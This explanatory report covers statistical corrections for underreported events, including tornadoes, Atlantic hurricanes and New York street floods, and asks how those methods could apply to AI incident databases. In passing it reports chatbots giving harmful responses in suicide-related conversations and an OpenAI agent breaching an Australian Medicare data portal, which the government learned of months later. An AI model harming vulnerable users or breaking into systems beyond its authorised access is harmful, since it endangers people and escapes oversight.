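As with AI incidents, the counts depend only on the product of the true frequency and the reporting rate. For any positive number c, c × λ and r/c give the same μ in every cell, so they fit the data as well as λ and r do, as long as no reporting rate exceeds 1. In the example cell, 1.28 expected reports could mean 2.4 tornadoes with 53% reported, 4.8 with 27% reported, or 1.28 with all of them reported. Statisticians call such factors confounded. Another century of records would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate the two factors.

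Comparing neighbouring places gives the ratio between their reporting rates, but not the rates themselves. If a group of town cells has 20 reported tornadoes, an equal area of surrounding countryside has 6, and the weather is the same in both, then the reporting rate in the countryside must be 30% of the rate in the towns. But the town and countryside rates could be 100% and 30%, which would mean 20 true tornadoes in each area, or 60% and 18%, which would mean about 33.

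Potvin and colleagues ran into this problem when they first fitted the model to separate blocks of the map. The estimated tornado frequencies and reporting rates jumped at the borders between blocks, where neither the weather nor the observers could have changed so abruptly. The team suspected that earlier studies had the same unnoticed fault, since a model can reproduce the reported counts very well even when it separates tornado frequency from reporting rate poorly.

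Trends over time are confounded in the same way. Suppose the expected count grows by a steady percentage each year:

μᵢ(y) = λᵢ × rᵢ × e^(g·(y − 1996))

Here y is the year and g is the growth rate. With g = 0.016, the number of reports doubles in about 43 years. The predictions are identical in every cell and year whether the last factor belongs to λ (tornadoes become twice as common) or to r (people report twice as large a share of them).

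The estimated trend can therefore depend on whether researchers attribute growth in reports to more tornadoes or to better reporting. Elsner and colleagues fitted a model to county data with terms for population density and calendar year, and treated the year terms as a control for better observation. If tornadoes had also become more common, the year terms would have absorbed that increase. In the 2022 paper, Potvin and colleagues tried a growth term in both the true frequency and the reporting rate. When they put it in the true frequency, tornadoes appeared to have nearly doubled since 1975. When they put it in the reporting rate, the highest rates came out far below 1 in the early years and far above 1 in the late ones, and a reporting rate above 1 is impossible.

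### Assuming complete reporting where many people live

Researchers need information from outside the counts to separate the true frequency from the reporting rate. Potvin and colleagues assume that people report every tornado in cells above the threshold density. In those cells r equals 1, so the reported frequency is the true frequency. Comparing other cells with these gives the reporting rates everywhere else. An anchor is a part of the data, like these cells, where researchers know the reporting rate or assume that reporting is complete. In the example with 20 reports in town and 6 in the countryside, assuming complete reporting in town rules out reporting rates of 60% and 18% and leaves 100% and 30%.

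This assumption also makes trends measurable, provided that it holds in every period. Potvin and colleagues abandoned the models with a growth term and instead fitted the original model separately to overlapping five-year periods. Suppose the towns had 20 reports in both an early and a late period, while reports from the countryside rose from 6 to 12. Then the true frequency stayed flat and the countryside's reporting rate rose from 30% to 60%. If the towns' reports had instead risen from 20 to 40, the countryside's reporting rate would have stayed at 30% and the true number of tornadoes would have doubled. The estimated trend in true tornadoes therefore comes largely from the trend in reports from populous areas.

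Two observations support the assumption that urban reporting was complete. When Potvin and colleagues grouped cells by population density, the average number of reports per cell rose with density and then levelled off in the most populous cells, as it should once hardly any tornadoes are missing. They also calculated the average year of the reports in each group. In the three densest groups, it was very close to 1996.5, the midpoint of the period. In the other groups, it was between about 1998 and 2000 because a larger share of their reports came late, which means reporting improved mostly outside the cities. Neither observation proves the assumption, because both patterns would look the same if city dwellers had missed a steady 20% of tornadoes throughout.

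A constant error of that kind would distort the totals but not the trends, because it would change every year's estimate by the same proportion. If populous cells reported only 80% of their tornadoes instead of the assumed 100%, an overall reporting rate estimated at 45% would actually be 36%, and an estimate of 1,544 tornadoes a year should have been 1,930. An error that changed over time would be much worse, because it would also distort the trends. If urban reporting had improved from 80% to 100% while the model assumed 100% throughout, a constant number of tornadoes would look like a 25% increase, and a 20% decline would look like no change.

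The estimate depends on where the threshold is set, as well as on the assumption that reporting is complete above it. If the threshold is too low, the model treats cells with unreported tornadoes as complete and underestimates the true total. One of the failed time-dependent models put the threshold near 10,000 people per square kilometre and estimated an overall reporting rate of 21%, less than half the usual estimate. Potvin and colleagues rejected that threshold as implausibly high. Choosing among the thresholds they considered reasonable in 2019 had changed the overall rate by only a few percentage points.

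The floor for remote areas took more judgement. In the 2019 version, floors of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 predicted the reported counts about equally well, as the confounding would imply. Potvin and colleagues chose 0.3 because the lower values gave reporting rates that seemed too low for the western plains, where the land is flat and storm chasers are common. With a floor of 0.2, or none at all, the belt of highest tornado frequency moved noticeably west. The 2022 model estimates the floor at 0.26 along with everything else, which is close to the 0.25 they had rejected. The map of remote areas is therefore much less certain than the overall total.

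### What the correction finds

Over the whole period, people reported about 680 tornadoes a year in the study area. Potvin and colleagues estimate that about 1,544 occurred each year (credible interval 1,440 to 1,648) and that the reporting rate was 45% (42% to 48%). These intervals are narrow because the model treats the anchor as known, which leaves out what is probably the largest uncertainty. The simpler 2019 model also gave 45%, but it used nearly the same data and the same anchor, so the agreement shows only that the refinements made little difference.

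Reporting drops quickly outside cities. According to the 2019 paper, people reported more than 90% of the tornadoes within 5 km of a city with over 100,000 people, but less than 70% of those 20 to 25 km away. The undercount is even larger for strong tornadoes, partly because surveyors often rate them too low in sparsely populated areas.

The reporting rate roughly doubled between 1975 and 2018. Almost all of that improvement came before the last 10 to 15 years of the period, and nearly half of all tornadoes still went unreported in those later years. The estimated true frequency has no statistically significant trend, so most or all of the rise in reported tornadoes came from better reporting. The true frequency could still have risen or fallen modestly, by too little to distinguish from year-to-year variation.

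The plateau makes it easier to compare recent years. *Tornado Damage and Frequency* (Pielke, 2026) reports more than 1,900 tornadoes nationwide in 2025, the most since 2011. Unless reporting has improved again since 2018, more tornadoes than usual actually occurred that year.

Potvin and colleagues also conclude that the false alarm rate for tornado warnings and the share of tornadoes with a warning are both lower than the official figures. Forecasters count a warning as a false alarm if no tornado is recorded, but some of these warnings were probably followed by tornadoes that nobody saw. Other unseen tornadoes struck where there was no warning, and the official figures leave out these misses.

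### Testing the model, and the Canadian disagreement

Both papers use cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model to part of the data and check its predictions against the rest. The 2019 model explained 16% of the variation in reported counts between 10 km cells, 73% between areas 50 km across, and over 90% between areas at least 100 km across. The predictions should improve with area if chance dominates in small cells and averages out in large ones.

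Potvin and colleagues tested the 2022 model on held-back blocks of the map, each 300 km across, and grouped the predictions by population density. The model did far better than a naive alternative that assumed complete reporting everywhere and gave each cell the average count of its block. But it made substantial errors in the emptiest cells and even larger ones in the most crowded. Potvin and colleagues take the errors in crowded cells as a sign that the estimated threshold of 100 people per square kilometre is too low. The raw data also suggest this, since reported counts drop sharply as density falls from about 1,000 to 100 people per square kilometre. If the threshold is too low, the true number of tornadoes is higher than 1,544 a year.

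Cross-validation does little to test the anchor. The held-back data are reported counts, and two models with the same product of frequency and reporting rate predict them equally well. In 2019 Potvin and colleagues left the anchor out while comparing explanatory variables, because it made no difference to the accuracy of the predicted counts.

Canadian studies by Cheng and colleagues from 2013 and 2015 disagree with the American estimate, finding that virtually all tornadoes are reported where population density exceeds only 6 or 7 people per square kilometre. A district with 10 people per square kilometre would miss virtually none of its tornadoes by the Canadian estimate, but almost half by the American one, using the decay constant in the table above. Potvin and colleagues see no obvious reason why Canadians should be so much better at reporting tornadoes. They think it plausible that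 the Canadian models lacked an adequate anchor and so failed to separate how often tornadoes occur from how often they are reported. This is a reasonable guess, given how easily their own model went wrong without an anchor, but they did not refit the Canadian data to check it.

Two places with the same population density can also differ in ways that the model leaves out. On the Great Plains, people can see for long distances, and chasers gather there every spring. The Southeast has more trees and hills and fewer chasers, so a tornado there is easier to miss, even at the same population density. A single curve for both regions probably adds too many tornadoes to the Plains and to thinly populated areas with good radar coverage. Potvin and colleagues suggest fitting the regions separately, though this leaves less data for each fit.

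### Sending modern storms past old ships

Hurricane researchers have a more direct way to estimate a past reporting rate. Satellites have covered the whole Atlantic since the late 1960s, so the recent record is close to complete. Before the Second World War, a storm that stayed at sea was recorded only if a ship encountered it, and archives preserve the positions of many of those ships. Researchers can therefore lay a modern storm's track over the ship positions from an earlier year, such as 1885, and check whether any ship would have encountered the storm.

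*Is the number of North Atlantic tropical cyclones significantly underestimated?* (Chang and Guo, 2007) used an early version of this replay, running storms from 1976 to 2005 against ship positions from 1900 to 1965. Vecchi and Knutson (2008), in *On Estimates of Historical North Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*, extended the method back to 1878, using storms from the 41 years between 1966 and 2006. For each earlier year, they shifted the storms' dates by up to 30 days either way in five-day steps, which gave 13 versions. They combined each version with 50 random draws for storm size, because ships are more likely to meet a wide storm. This gave 13 × 50 × 41, or 26,650, simulated seasons for each year before satellites. A storm counted as detected if its gale-force winds reached land or if two ships independently came within them.

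Vecchi and Knutson add the average number of undetected storms per simulated season to the recorded number for that year. They chose to add rather than multiply by a factor because, in their simulations, seasons with more detected storms did not have more missed ones. Multiplying would assume that busy years had more missing storms.

Three years later, *Estimating Annual Numbers of Atlantic Hurricanes Missing from the HURDAT Database* (Vecchi and Knutson, 2011) applied the method to hurricanes, which are storms with winds above 33 metres per second. HURDAT is the official Atlantic storm record. The detection rule was stricter because someone had to recognise the storm as a hurricane. Either its hurricane-force winds had to reach land, or ships had to meet its gale-force winds at two of its six-hourly positions and its hurricane-force winds at one or more of those positions.

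By this estimate, observers missed about three hurricanes a year around 1880 and about half a hurricane a year just before satellites. The number missed rose temporarily during both world wars, when fewer ship reports survived. In the official record, the number of hurricanes a year increased by 1.42 per century between 1878 and 2008, which is statistically significant (p = 0.021). After the correction, the trend is a decrease of 1.01 per century, which is not significant (p = 0.18).

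Hurricanes that hit the United States provide a useful check, since people on the coast were much less likely to miss one. Their number had no significant trend over the same period, so the share of Atlantic hurricanes that hit the country declines in the official record. Adding the missing hurricanes almost eliminates this decline. The coastal record also has gaps, because parts of the US coast had too few inhabitants for complete reporting until about 1900.

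The replay estimates the reporting rate from ship positions and modern storm tracks, not from the old storm counts, so it avoids the confounding in the tornado model. The method still depends on the complete record of the satellite era, and it assumes that era's storms resemble earlier ones. If hurricanes a century ago more often stayed in the middle of the ocean, where there were few ships, then ships missed more of them than the replay suggests. Vecchi and Knutson also assume that every ship observes perfectly and never changes course to avoid a storm. Captains did try to avoid hurricanes, so this assumption probably makes the correction too small.

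The estimated trend can depend on the starting year. After the correction, the 2008 paper finds no significant increase in tropical storms, which include weaker systems than hurricanes, from 1878 to 2006. From 1900 to 2006, it finds a highly significant increase of about 4.2 storms a year per century. Starting in 1900 may exaggerate the increase because an unusually quiet period followed from 1910 to 1930. The trend from 1878 relies on data from the late nineteenth century, when ships were fewest and the correction is least certain.

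Vecchi, Landsea and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century*, extended the replay back to 1851 and added major hurricanes, those with winds above 50 metres per second. The official record has about three times as many major hurricanes in recent decades as in the mid-nineteenth century. After the correction, there is no significant trend from 1878 onwards, and the increase since the 1970s looks like a recovery from an unusually quiet period.

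### Tracking the conditions that produce storms

Meteorologists can also work around missing reports by studying the weather that makes tornadoes likely. Tornadoes need warm, moist, unstable air and winds that change strongly with height. Forecasters combine these conditions into an index called the significant tornado parameter. They can calculate it for past dates from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining a computer model with surviving measurements. Neither the model nor the measurements depend on whether anyone saw a tornado.

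For 1979 to 2017, meteorologists calculated the index every three hours on a grid of 32 km cells covering the United States, took each day's highest value in each cell and added these up over the year. The yearly totals explained 44% of the variation in reported tornadoes. Monthly totals explained about as much in several winter and spring months, but only 9% in August. One reason the index leaves some variation unexplained is that tornadoes need something to set off a thunderstorm as well as favourable air, and the index doesn't measure that trigger.

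The index is more useful for regional changes than for a national total. Favourable conditions became less common over parts of Texas, Oklahoma and Colorado and more common in a band from Mississippi and Alabama up to Illinois and Indiana, and reported tornadoes changed in the same directions. The eastward shift in the record is therefore unlikely to be only a result of better reporting in the east. Potvin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their corrected counts, which show a slightly stronger shift than the raw ones. In Kansas, however, reported tornadoes increased while favourable conditions stayed flat or declined, which could be due to more observers or to a weakness in the index.

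Researchers have to test an index of this kind against the tornado reports it is meant to replace, so if the two match poorly, either could be wrong. To estimate the number of missing tornadoes from the index, they also need to know how many tornadoes a given amount of favourable weather produces, which requires data from a period or region with complete reporting.

For Atlantic storms, the conditions-based approach and the ship replay lead to opposite conclusions. *Atlantic tropical cyclones downscaled from climate reanalyses show increasing activity over past 150 years* (2021) simulates storms from the reconstructed climate instead of counting recorded ones, and it finds a real increase where Vecchi and colleagues attribute the increase to changes in observation. The simulations don't require a ship to have encountered each storm, but reconstructions of nineteenth-century weather also rely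 on sparse measurements, many of them from ships. The replay depends less on a climate model, but it assumes that storms in the 1880s followed roughly the same tracks as modern ones.

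## Can the tornado corrections be applied to AI incident counts?

Parts of the tornado corrections can be applied to AI incident counts, but only for one kind of harm at a time and only where researchers can find an anchor. No published study appears to have tried this, so the matching of parts, the two-group example and the replay procedure in this section are reasoning by analogy, not findings from either field. Potvin and colleagues expected their method to extend to other underreported events, but their examples were hail and damaging wind, which are much more like tornadoes than chatbot conversations are.

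### What would fill each role

| Part of the model | In the tornado studies | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | A 10 km square | One type of system in one country, language or sector |
| Size of the cell | The same area everywhere | Conversations, miles or users, different in every cell |
| Predictor of reporting | Population density | News coverage, language, access to courts |
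| Anchor | Cells with at least 100 people per square kilometre | A group of incidents that nearly always become public |
| Link between cells | Neighbouring areas have similar weather | People in different places use the same software |

Tornado cells are easy to draw because every tornado has a location, but an AI incident can have several, for example when a British company uses an American model to reject a job applicant in Kenya. It is probably best to assign each incident to the victim's country, since whether the case becomes public depends largely on the victim's access to journalists and courts.

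AI data are also much scarcer. The tornado model used about 30,000 reports, while the AIID has about 1,700 incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to get 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Divided among 50 countries, ten types of system and ten years, that is an average of fewer than two per cell. The tornado data had fewer reports per cell on average, but the model used a single curve to describe reporting in all 28,800 cells. Narrower categories of AI incident have even less data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID over 128 months, and none in 57 per cent of those months.

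The tornado model needs no separate term for exposure because its cells all have the same area. For AI incidents, where a cell would be one product in one country, use can differ a thousandfold between cells. Researchers would therefore need usage figures for each cell, which companies rarely publish.

The predictor of reporting should affect how many incidents people report but not how many happen. Population density roughly meets this condition, because towns have little effect on tornadoes. News coverage of AI is a worse candidate, since it is probably heaviest where people use AI most. Among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to US securities filings, five companies accounted for 76 per cent. Those companies have huge numbers of users and constant press attention, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much of their share is due to each of these two factors.

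Tornado counts level off in the most populous cells, which suggests a way to check whether AI incident data has an anchor. Researchers could take one chatbot, calculate recorded incidents per million users in each country, and order the countries by news coverage. If the rate levels off among the best-covered countries, reporting there may be nearly complete and could serve as the anchor, but if the rate is still rising, there is no anchor.

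The anchor must also be the same kind of event as the incidents researchers want to estimate. Tornadoes in towns can anchor estimates of rural ones because they are the same phenomenon. A complete list of fatal robotaxi crashes might help researchers estimate how many such crashes are missing elsewhere, but not how many minor collisions or chatbot harms are missing. Monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AIID have a correlation of only 0.12 with the crash reports that California law requires, so self-driving incidents as a whole would make a poor anchor.

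### A worked example with two groups

Suppose two groups of people use the same chatbot. Group A lives in countries with many technology reporters and affordable courts, and group B in countries with few of either. In one year, a database records 40 incidents among A's 20 million users and 10 among B's 30 million. (All of these numbers are invented.)

If every incident in group A reaches the database, A's harm rate is 40 ÷ 20, or 2 incidents per million users. If the chatbot harms both groups at the same rate, B should have 2 × 30 = 60 incidents. The database has only 10 of them, so B's reporting rate is one sixth. The true total is then 40 + 60 = 100, twice the 50 on record.

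The counts cannot confirm either assumption, for the same reason that tornado counts cannot separate frequency from reporting. In general, the true total T is

T = (N_A ÷ r_A) × (1 + k × E_B ÷ E_A)

N_A is the number of recorded incidents in group A and r_A is A's reporting rate. E_A and E_B are the numbers of users, and k is B's harm rate divided by A's. Changing the two assumptions gives:

| Assumptions | True incidents in A | True incidents in B | B's reporting rate | True total |
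|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete, equal harm rates | 40 | 60 | 1/6 | 100 |
| A complete, B's harm rate half of A's | 40 | 30 | 1/3 | 70 |
| A half complete, equal harm rates | 80 | 120 | 1/12 | 200 |
| A half complete, B's harm rate half of A's | 80 | 60 | 1/6 | 140 |

The estimated total depends entirely on group A's count, because the 10 incidents recorded in group B determine B's reporting rate but do not appear in the formula. Chance variation in A's count therefore matters a lot. A group that averages 40 incidents a year will usually record between 28 and 52, so the estimate in the top row will usually fall between 70 and 130.

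Suppose that a year later the database records 60 incidents in A and 30 in B, with no change in the number of users. The count has risen by 80%, from 50 to 90. If reporting in A is complete and the harm rates are equal, the true total has risen by only 50%, from 100 to 150, and B's reporting rate has doubled to a third. The other three rows also give a rise of 50%. As in the tornado model, a constant error in A's reporting rate or in k changes the estimated total but not its percentage rise.

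If the error changes between years, the trend can shrink or disappear. If A's reporting rate improved from 50% to 75%, A had 80 true incidents in both years, and harm did not increase. If A's reporting was complete in both years, but the developer improved the chatbot in B's languages so that B's harm rate fell from equal to A's to half of A's, the true total rose from 100 to 105, not to 150.

Even a constant k no longer cancels out when the groups grow at different speeds. If B's users double to 60 million in the second year, the true total grows 2.4-fold if the two groups have equal harm rates, but 2.1-fold if B's rate is always half of A's. Chatbots are still spreading to new countries, so a real correction would probably have this problem.

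### A correction for unreported floods in New York

*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) applies a related model to street floods that New York residents reported to 311, the city's service for non-emergency problems. The model comes from ecology, where it helps to map animal species that observers often overlook. An area with no reports may be dry, or it may have a flood that nobody reported.

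The main data are the reports that followed Hurricane Ida in September 2021. The city has 2,221 census tracts, small areas that the census uses. The team fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours, when 177 tracts had at least one, and tested it on reports from the following days.

For each tract, the model has an unknown (whether it flooded) and an observation (whether anyone reported a flood). It assumes that nobody reports a flood that did not happen, and that neighbouring tracts tend to flood together:

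P(tract i flooded, given its neighbours) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(θ₀ + θ₁ × Sᵢ)))

Sᵢ is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones. θ₀ (theta) sets how common flooding is overall, and θ₁ sets how strongly neighbours resemble each other. For Ida, the team estimated θ₁ at 0.15. If one neighbour changes from dry to flooded, Sᵢ rises by 2, which multiplies the odds that tract i flooded by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

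The reporting rate depends on each tract's population, income, education, racial composition, age and home ownership. Estimated rates range from about 10% to 90%, so a lack of reports is much stronger evidence against flooding in some tracts than in others. Suppose a tract has a 50% chance of having flooded, based on neighbouring tracts, but nobody there has reported anything. That chance falls to 9% if the tract's reporting rate is 90%, but only to 47% if the rate is 10%.

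Combining data from Ida and two other storms, Agostini and colleagues estimated that white residents' average reporting rate was 24% higher than Black residents', 18% higher than Hispanic residents' and 12% higher than Asian residents'. They also simulated sending inspectors to the 100 tracts most likely to have flooded among those without reports. Non-white and less educated residents' share of the inspections was closer to their share of the population when the model used varying reporting rates than when it used a single rate.

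The team validated the model by predicting which tracts would report floods later. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen tract with a later report above one without, so random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.68, a real but small improvement over using the share of neighbours that had already reported (0.65) and a standard method of interpolating on a map (0.63). The version with a uniform reporting rate also scored 0.68, so the test gives little support to the demographic differences in reporting rates. The test also checks predictions of reports rather than floods, a weakness it shares with cross-validation of the tornado model.

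The team therefore tested the model on simulated floods, where they knew which ones had gone unreported. The full model scored 0.64 at finding the unreported floods, and the uniform version only 0.52. The simulated floods followed the model's own assumptions, so the result shows that the fitting procedure works but not that real floods follow those assumptions.

One of the model's errors is especially relevant to AI. When population density was the only predictor, the model estimated that people in denser tracts were less likely to report floods. Agostini and colleagues explain that the model gives every tract the same underlying chance of flooding, although a large, thinly populated tract has more ground that can flood. The model therefore attributed the extra flood reports from large tracts to better reporting. The effect disappeared when the team divided the city into rectangles of similar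 size. A model of AI incidents would make the same mistake if it treated a country with 50 million users and one with 500,000 as equally likely to have an incident.

For AI, the neighbours could be countries where people use the same version of a chatbot. If users in the United States, Ireland and Australia report that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a medicine, it probably does so in Kenya too, even if no Kenyan newspaper has covered a case. Shared software may well link countries more closely than rain links census tracts. But the method can only infer that known failures also happen in places without reports, so it would miss a failure that nobody has reported anywhere. It would also have to drop the assumption that no reports are false, since the AIID accepts allegations.

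Agostini and colleagues suggest adding readings from a few flood sensors around the city. Similarly, surveying AI users in a handful of countries with no recorded incidents would test the estimates without relying on the press.

### Replaying one year's search

Vecchi and Knutson estimated how many storms were missed in earlier decades by checking which modern storms the ships of those decades would have detected. Researchers could adapt this method to AI incidents by applying one year's search to every year. They might choose 2022 and write down which news outlets the database drew on, which search terms its contributors used and what its editors accepted as an incident. They would then search the same outlets' archives for every year with the same terms and rules. They would count only incidents covered within, say, six months of the event, because journalists have had longer to write about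 older ones.

Suppose the full database grew from 100 incidents in one year to 300 in a later year, while the frozen search found 60 and then 90. Of the threefold growth, a factor of 1.5 also appears in the frozen search, and the remaining factor of 2 comes from wider searching and changed rules.

The factor of 1.5 still includes growth in use and any change in how often victims notice harm, companies disclose it and journalists write about it, so it does not measure growth in the harm rate. The replay holds constant only two of the six filters between an incident and the database, capture and scope. The ship replay covered more of the process because a storm that enough ships encountered usually entered the record.

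Search terms go out of date quickly. A list from early 2022 would not include "ChatGPT", and journalists now often write "AI" where they used to write "algorithm". Researchers could run the search with both an old list and a new one to see how much the trend depends on vocabulary. Dead links and closed outlets would also make the early years appear to have had fewer incidents than they did.

The inclusion rules are the easiest part to keep the same from year to year. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote their definitions in advance and had a language model apply them to all 9,001 incidents. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, they started from cases that the databases had already collected, so their fixed rules did not correct for changes in how the databases searched for incidents.

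For a full replay, the AIID would have to publish the submissions its editors rejected, the reasons for rejecting them, and dated versions of its editorial rules. It would also need to record how each contributor found an article, including any search terms they used. Much of this information may no longer exist for past years, but the AIID could start collecting it now.

AIM should be easier to replay because software makes the selection. The OECD could run its current classifier over the stored articles from every year. For outsiders to do this, the OECD would have to publish its list of news sources for each month, the classifier's instructions and model version, and the groups of articles that the classifier rejected. It would also have to let users download the whole database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they can download at most 100 results at a time. The OECD would also need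 to keep a working copy of the language model, since companies regularly retire old ones.

Researchers could also run the replay in the other direction, which is closer to what the hurricane studies did. They would take, for example, 360 incidents from 2025 and check how many they could have found with the sources and search terms of 2021. If they could have found only 120, the old search was a third as effective as the new one, and 100 incidents recorded in 2021 correspond to about 300 by today's methods. This assumes that the incidents of 2021 were as easy to find as those of 2025, which is doubtful because the mix has shifted so much towards deepfakes.

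### Tests of model behaviour in place of storm conditions

Meteorologists can track the air conditions that favour tornadoes without relying on witnesses. The closest equivalent for AI is to multiply how often a system fails in tests by how much people use it in the relevant situation, since neither number depends on journalists.

Mengesha and colleagues did this for their estimate of harmful chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that all chatbots together had about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team used the company's test results to estimate that ChatGPT gave an undesired response in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

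Multiplying these figures gives about 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024, with about 31,000 undesired responses. In December 2025 there were about 365,000 conversations a week but only about 29,000 undesired responses, so the weekly number of undesired responses had returned to roughly its starting level. The yearly totals rose and don't show this reversal, because most of the 2025 total came before the improvements. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

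The estimated number of harmful responses can also be used to check the incident counts. It rose 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the number of individual cases of suicide or self-harm that the team found in the AIID tripled, from two to six. Taken literally, this means that a harmful response was about 1.8 times as likely to lead to a recorded case in 2025 as in 2024. These counts are far too small to show that reporting improved, but the same comparison would be useful for a more common harm.

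Test results have biases of their own. OpenAI measured its failure rates on conversations it had selected as challenging, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary conversations. Safeguards can also weaken over long conversations, which a short test misses. If a company changes its test questions, the failure rate can change even though the product hasn't. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, they found only a 59% probability that conversations had increased while harm per conversation had fallen.

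Estimating injuries would also require finding out how many harmful responses lead to one. The approach hardly works for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not reveal how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### How AI incidents differ from tornadoes

A tornado in 2018 was the same kind of event as one in 1975, so Potvin and colleagues could combine 44 years of data and use five-year periods to study trends. But companies replace AI systems within months. If the share of undesired responses really fell from 60% to 8% between July and October 2025, even a single year of ChatGPT data covers several different products. Shorter periods would help, but the AIID has only 362 incidents for 2025, or about 30 a month across all types of AI.

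AI use can also change abruptly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* traces the number of driverless cars in California through three events: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. A smooth trend would blur these changes. Someone who knows the industry can find them by reading the reports, so the paper recommends expert panels over a purely statistical method.

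Unlike a tornado report, a report of an AI incident can prevent later incidents. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after its 2023 accident, and Uber suspended its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018. If developers fix problems sooner where the press covers them, group A in the worked example will be safer than group B. If the harm rate in B is twice the rate in A, the true total is 160 instead of 100. An update that reaches every user at once avoids this difference, but a fix for English alone does not. Deepfakes may have no fix of either kind, because people have copied the tools thousands of times and no company can recall them.

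People who report tornadoes do not cause them, but an AI developer builds the system, holds the logs and decides what to disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to securities filings and found that the companies had reported 33 of them there, or 1.7 per cent. When a large developer changes its disclosure policy, reporting can change in every country at once, including the anchor countries. Adding more countries to the model would not average out the resulting error, and the model's credible intervals would be too narrow.

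A first attempt would be most likely to succeed if it covered a single product over a period without major updates, had usage figures for each country, and counted a harm so serious that it rarely goes unreported in well-covered countries. Serious robotaxi crashes come closest to meeting these conditions, but robotaxis mostly drive in cities where reporters and regulators already follow such crashes, so the correction would add little. It would add far more for deepfake scams or unfair credit decisions, but researchers have neither an anchor nor a good measure of exposure for those harms.

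## Can counts be adjusted for growing use, late reports and media attention?

Analysts can adjust AI incident counts for growing use, late reports and media attention, but they can be much more confident in some of these adjustments than in others. The dates in a database show how late reports usually arrive. Adjusting for growing use requires usage figures from outside the database, which exist for only a few kinds of AI. Media attention is the hardest to adjust for because harmful incidents attract it, so removing its effect can also remove a real increase in harm.

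Unlike the tornado methods, these adjustments have already been used on AI data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* combines all three, following the way epidemiologists handle incomplete disease reports. It first corrects counts for the most recent months for late reports, then divides by exposure, and finally removes the estimated effect of media attention. It applies the first two steps to self-driving cars and all three to deepfakes.

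### Late reports

The latest months in an incident database tend to look quiet, because reports of many of their incidents have not arrived yet. Nowcasting estimates the missing ones from how long earlier reports took. If F(a) is the share of incidents that people report within a days, then

estimated incidents = recorded incidents ÷ F(a)

For self-driving cars, the team fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Its mean is 2.84 and its standard deviation 2.59, with delays in days. The median delay is therefore e^2.84, or about 17 days. The logarithm of 30 is 3.40, which lies (3.40 − 2.84) ÷ 2.59 = 0.22 standard deviations above the mean, and 59% of a bell curve lies below that point. So if the database has 10 incidents that happened 30 days ago, the true number is probably about 17. The same curve gives these corrections for other ages:

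| Age of the incidents | Share already reported | Multiply the count by |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 36% | 2.7 |
| 30 days | 59% | 1.7 |
| 90 days | 74% | 1.4 |
| 180 days | 82% | 1.2 |
| 365 days | 88% | 1.1 |

A month that has just ended needs a larger correction than the one in the 30-day row, because most of its incidents are less than 30 days old. On average across the month, only about 44% of incidents have already been reported, so 10 recorded incidents imply about 23.

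The slowest reports are the hardest to correct for. According to the fitted curve, 18% of incidents are still missing after six months, but the team corrected only the last six months because 95% of the delays they observed were shorter than that. They also discarded delays of more than five years.

According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear of it until September. Anyone who counted June's incidents in July would have missed it. The self-driving curve allows for delays this long, since it puts about a quarter of reports later than 90 days. But a car crash happens in front of witnesses, while the delay for a break-in by an AI agent depends on when the company checks its logs and whom it decides to tell. When OpenAI began publishing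 such cases in September, it released several months' worth together. A curve fitted to earlier delays would not have predicted that batch, and a curve fitted to the batch would add too many incidents if the company now reports promptly. The paper leaves delay models that change over time to future work.

Delays for deepfakes have already shortened a great deal. Before 2019, people often discovered a case years after it happened. Since 2021, the median delay has been one day and the mean 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents have come to light within four months. The correction therefore applies only to the last four months of the deepfake series, and it never multiplies a month's count by more than five.

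Those delays look short compared with how old incidents are when the AIID adds them. More than a quarter of the 148 incidents its editors added between May and July 2026 were at least four months old, though a backlog explains part of the difference, and the 148 cover every kind of AI. The definition of delay may matter too, because the team measured the time from the incident date to the report date. If the report date is the day an article appeared, that measure leaves out the time until somebody submits the article and an editor accepts it. This extra time also keeps recent totals low.

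Even with a perfect delay curve, multiplying a monthly count of zero still gives zero, and more than half of the months in the self-driving series have no recorded incidents. Nowcasting also covers only incidents that somebody will eventually report, so it misses those that nobody ever reports, which are the main concern of the tornado corrections.

### Growing use

The adjustment for exposure uses the count identity in logarithms:

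log(μₜ) = log(Eₜ) + log(recorded incidents per unit of exposure)

Here μₜ is the expected number of recorded incidents in month t, and Eₜ is the exposure in that month. The term log(Eₜ) is an offset, which means its coefficient is fixed at 1 instead of estimated, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. Any other change in the expected count reflects a change in the harm rate, the reporting rate or both.

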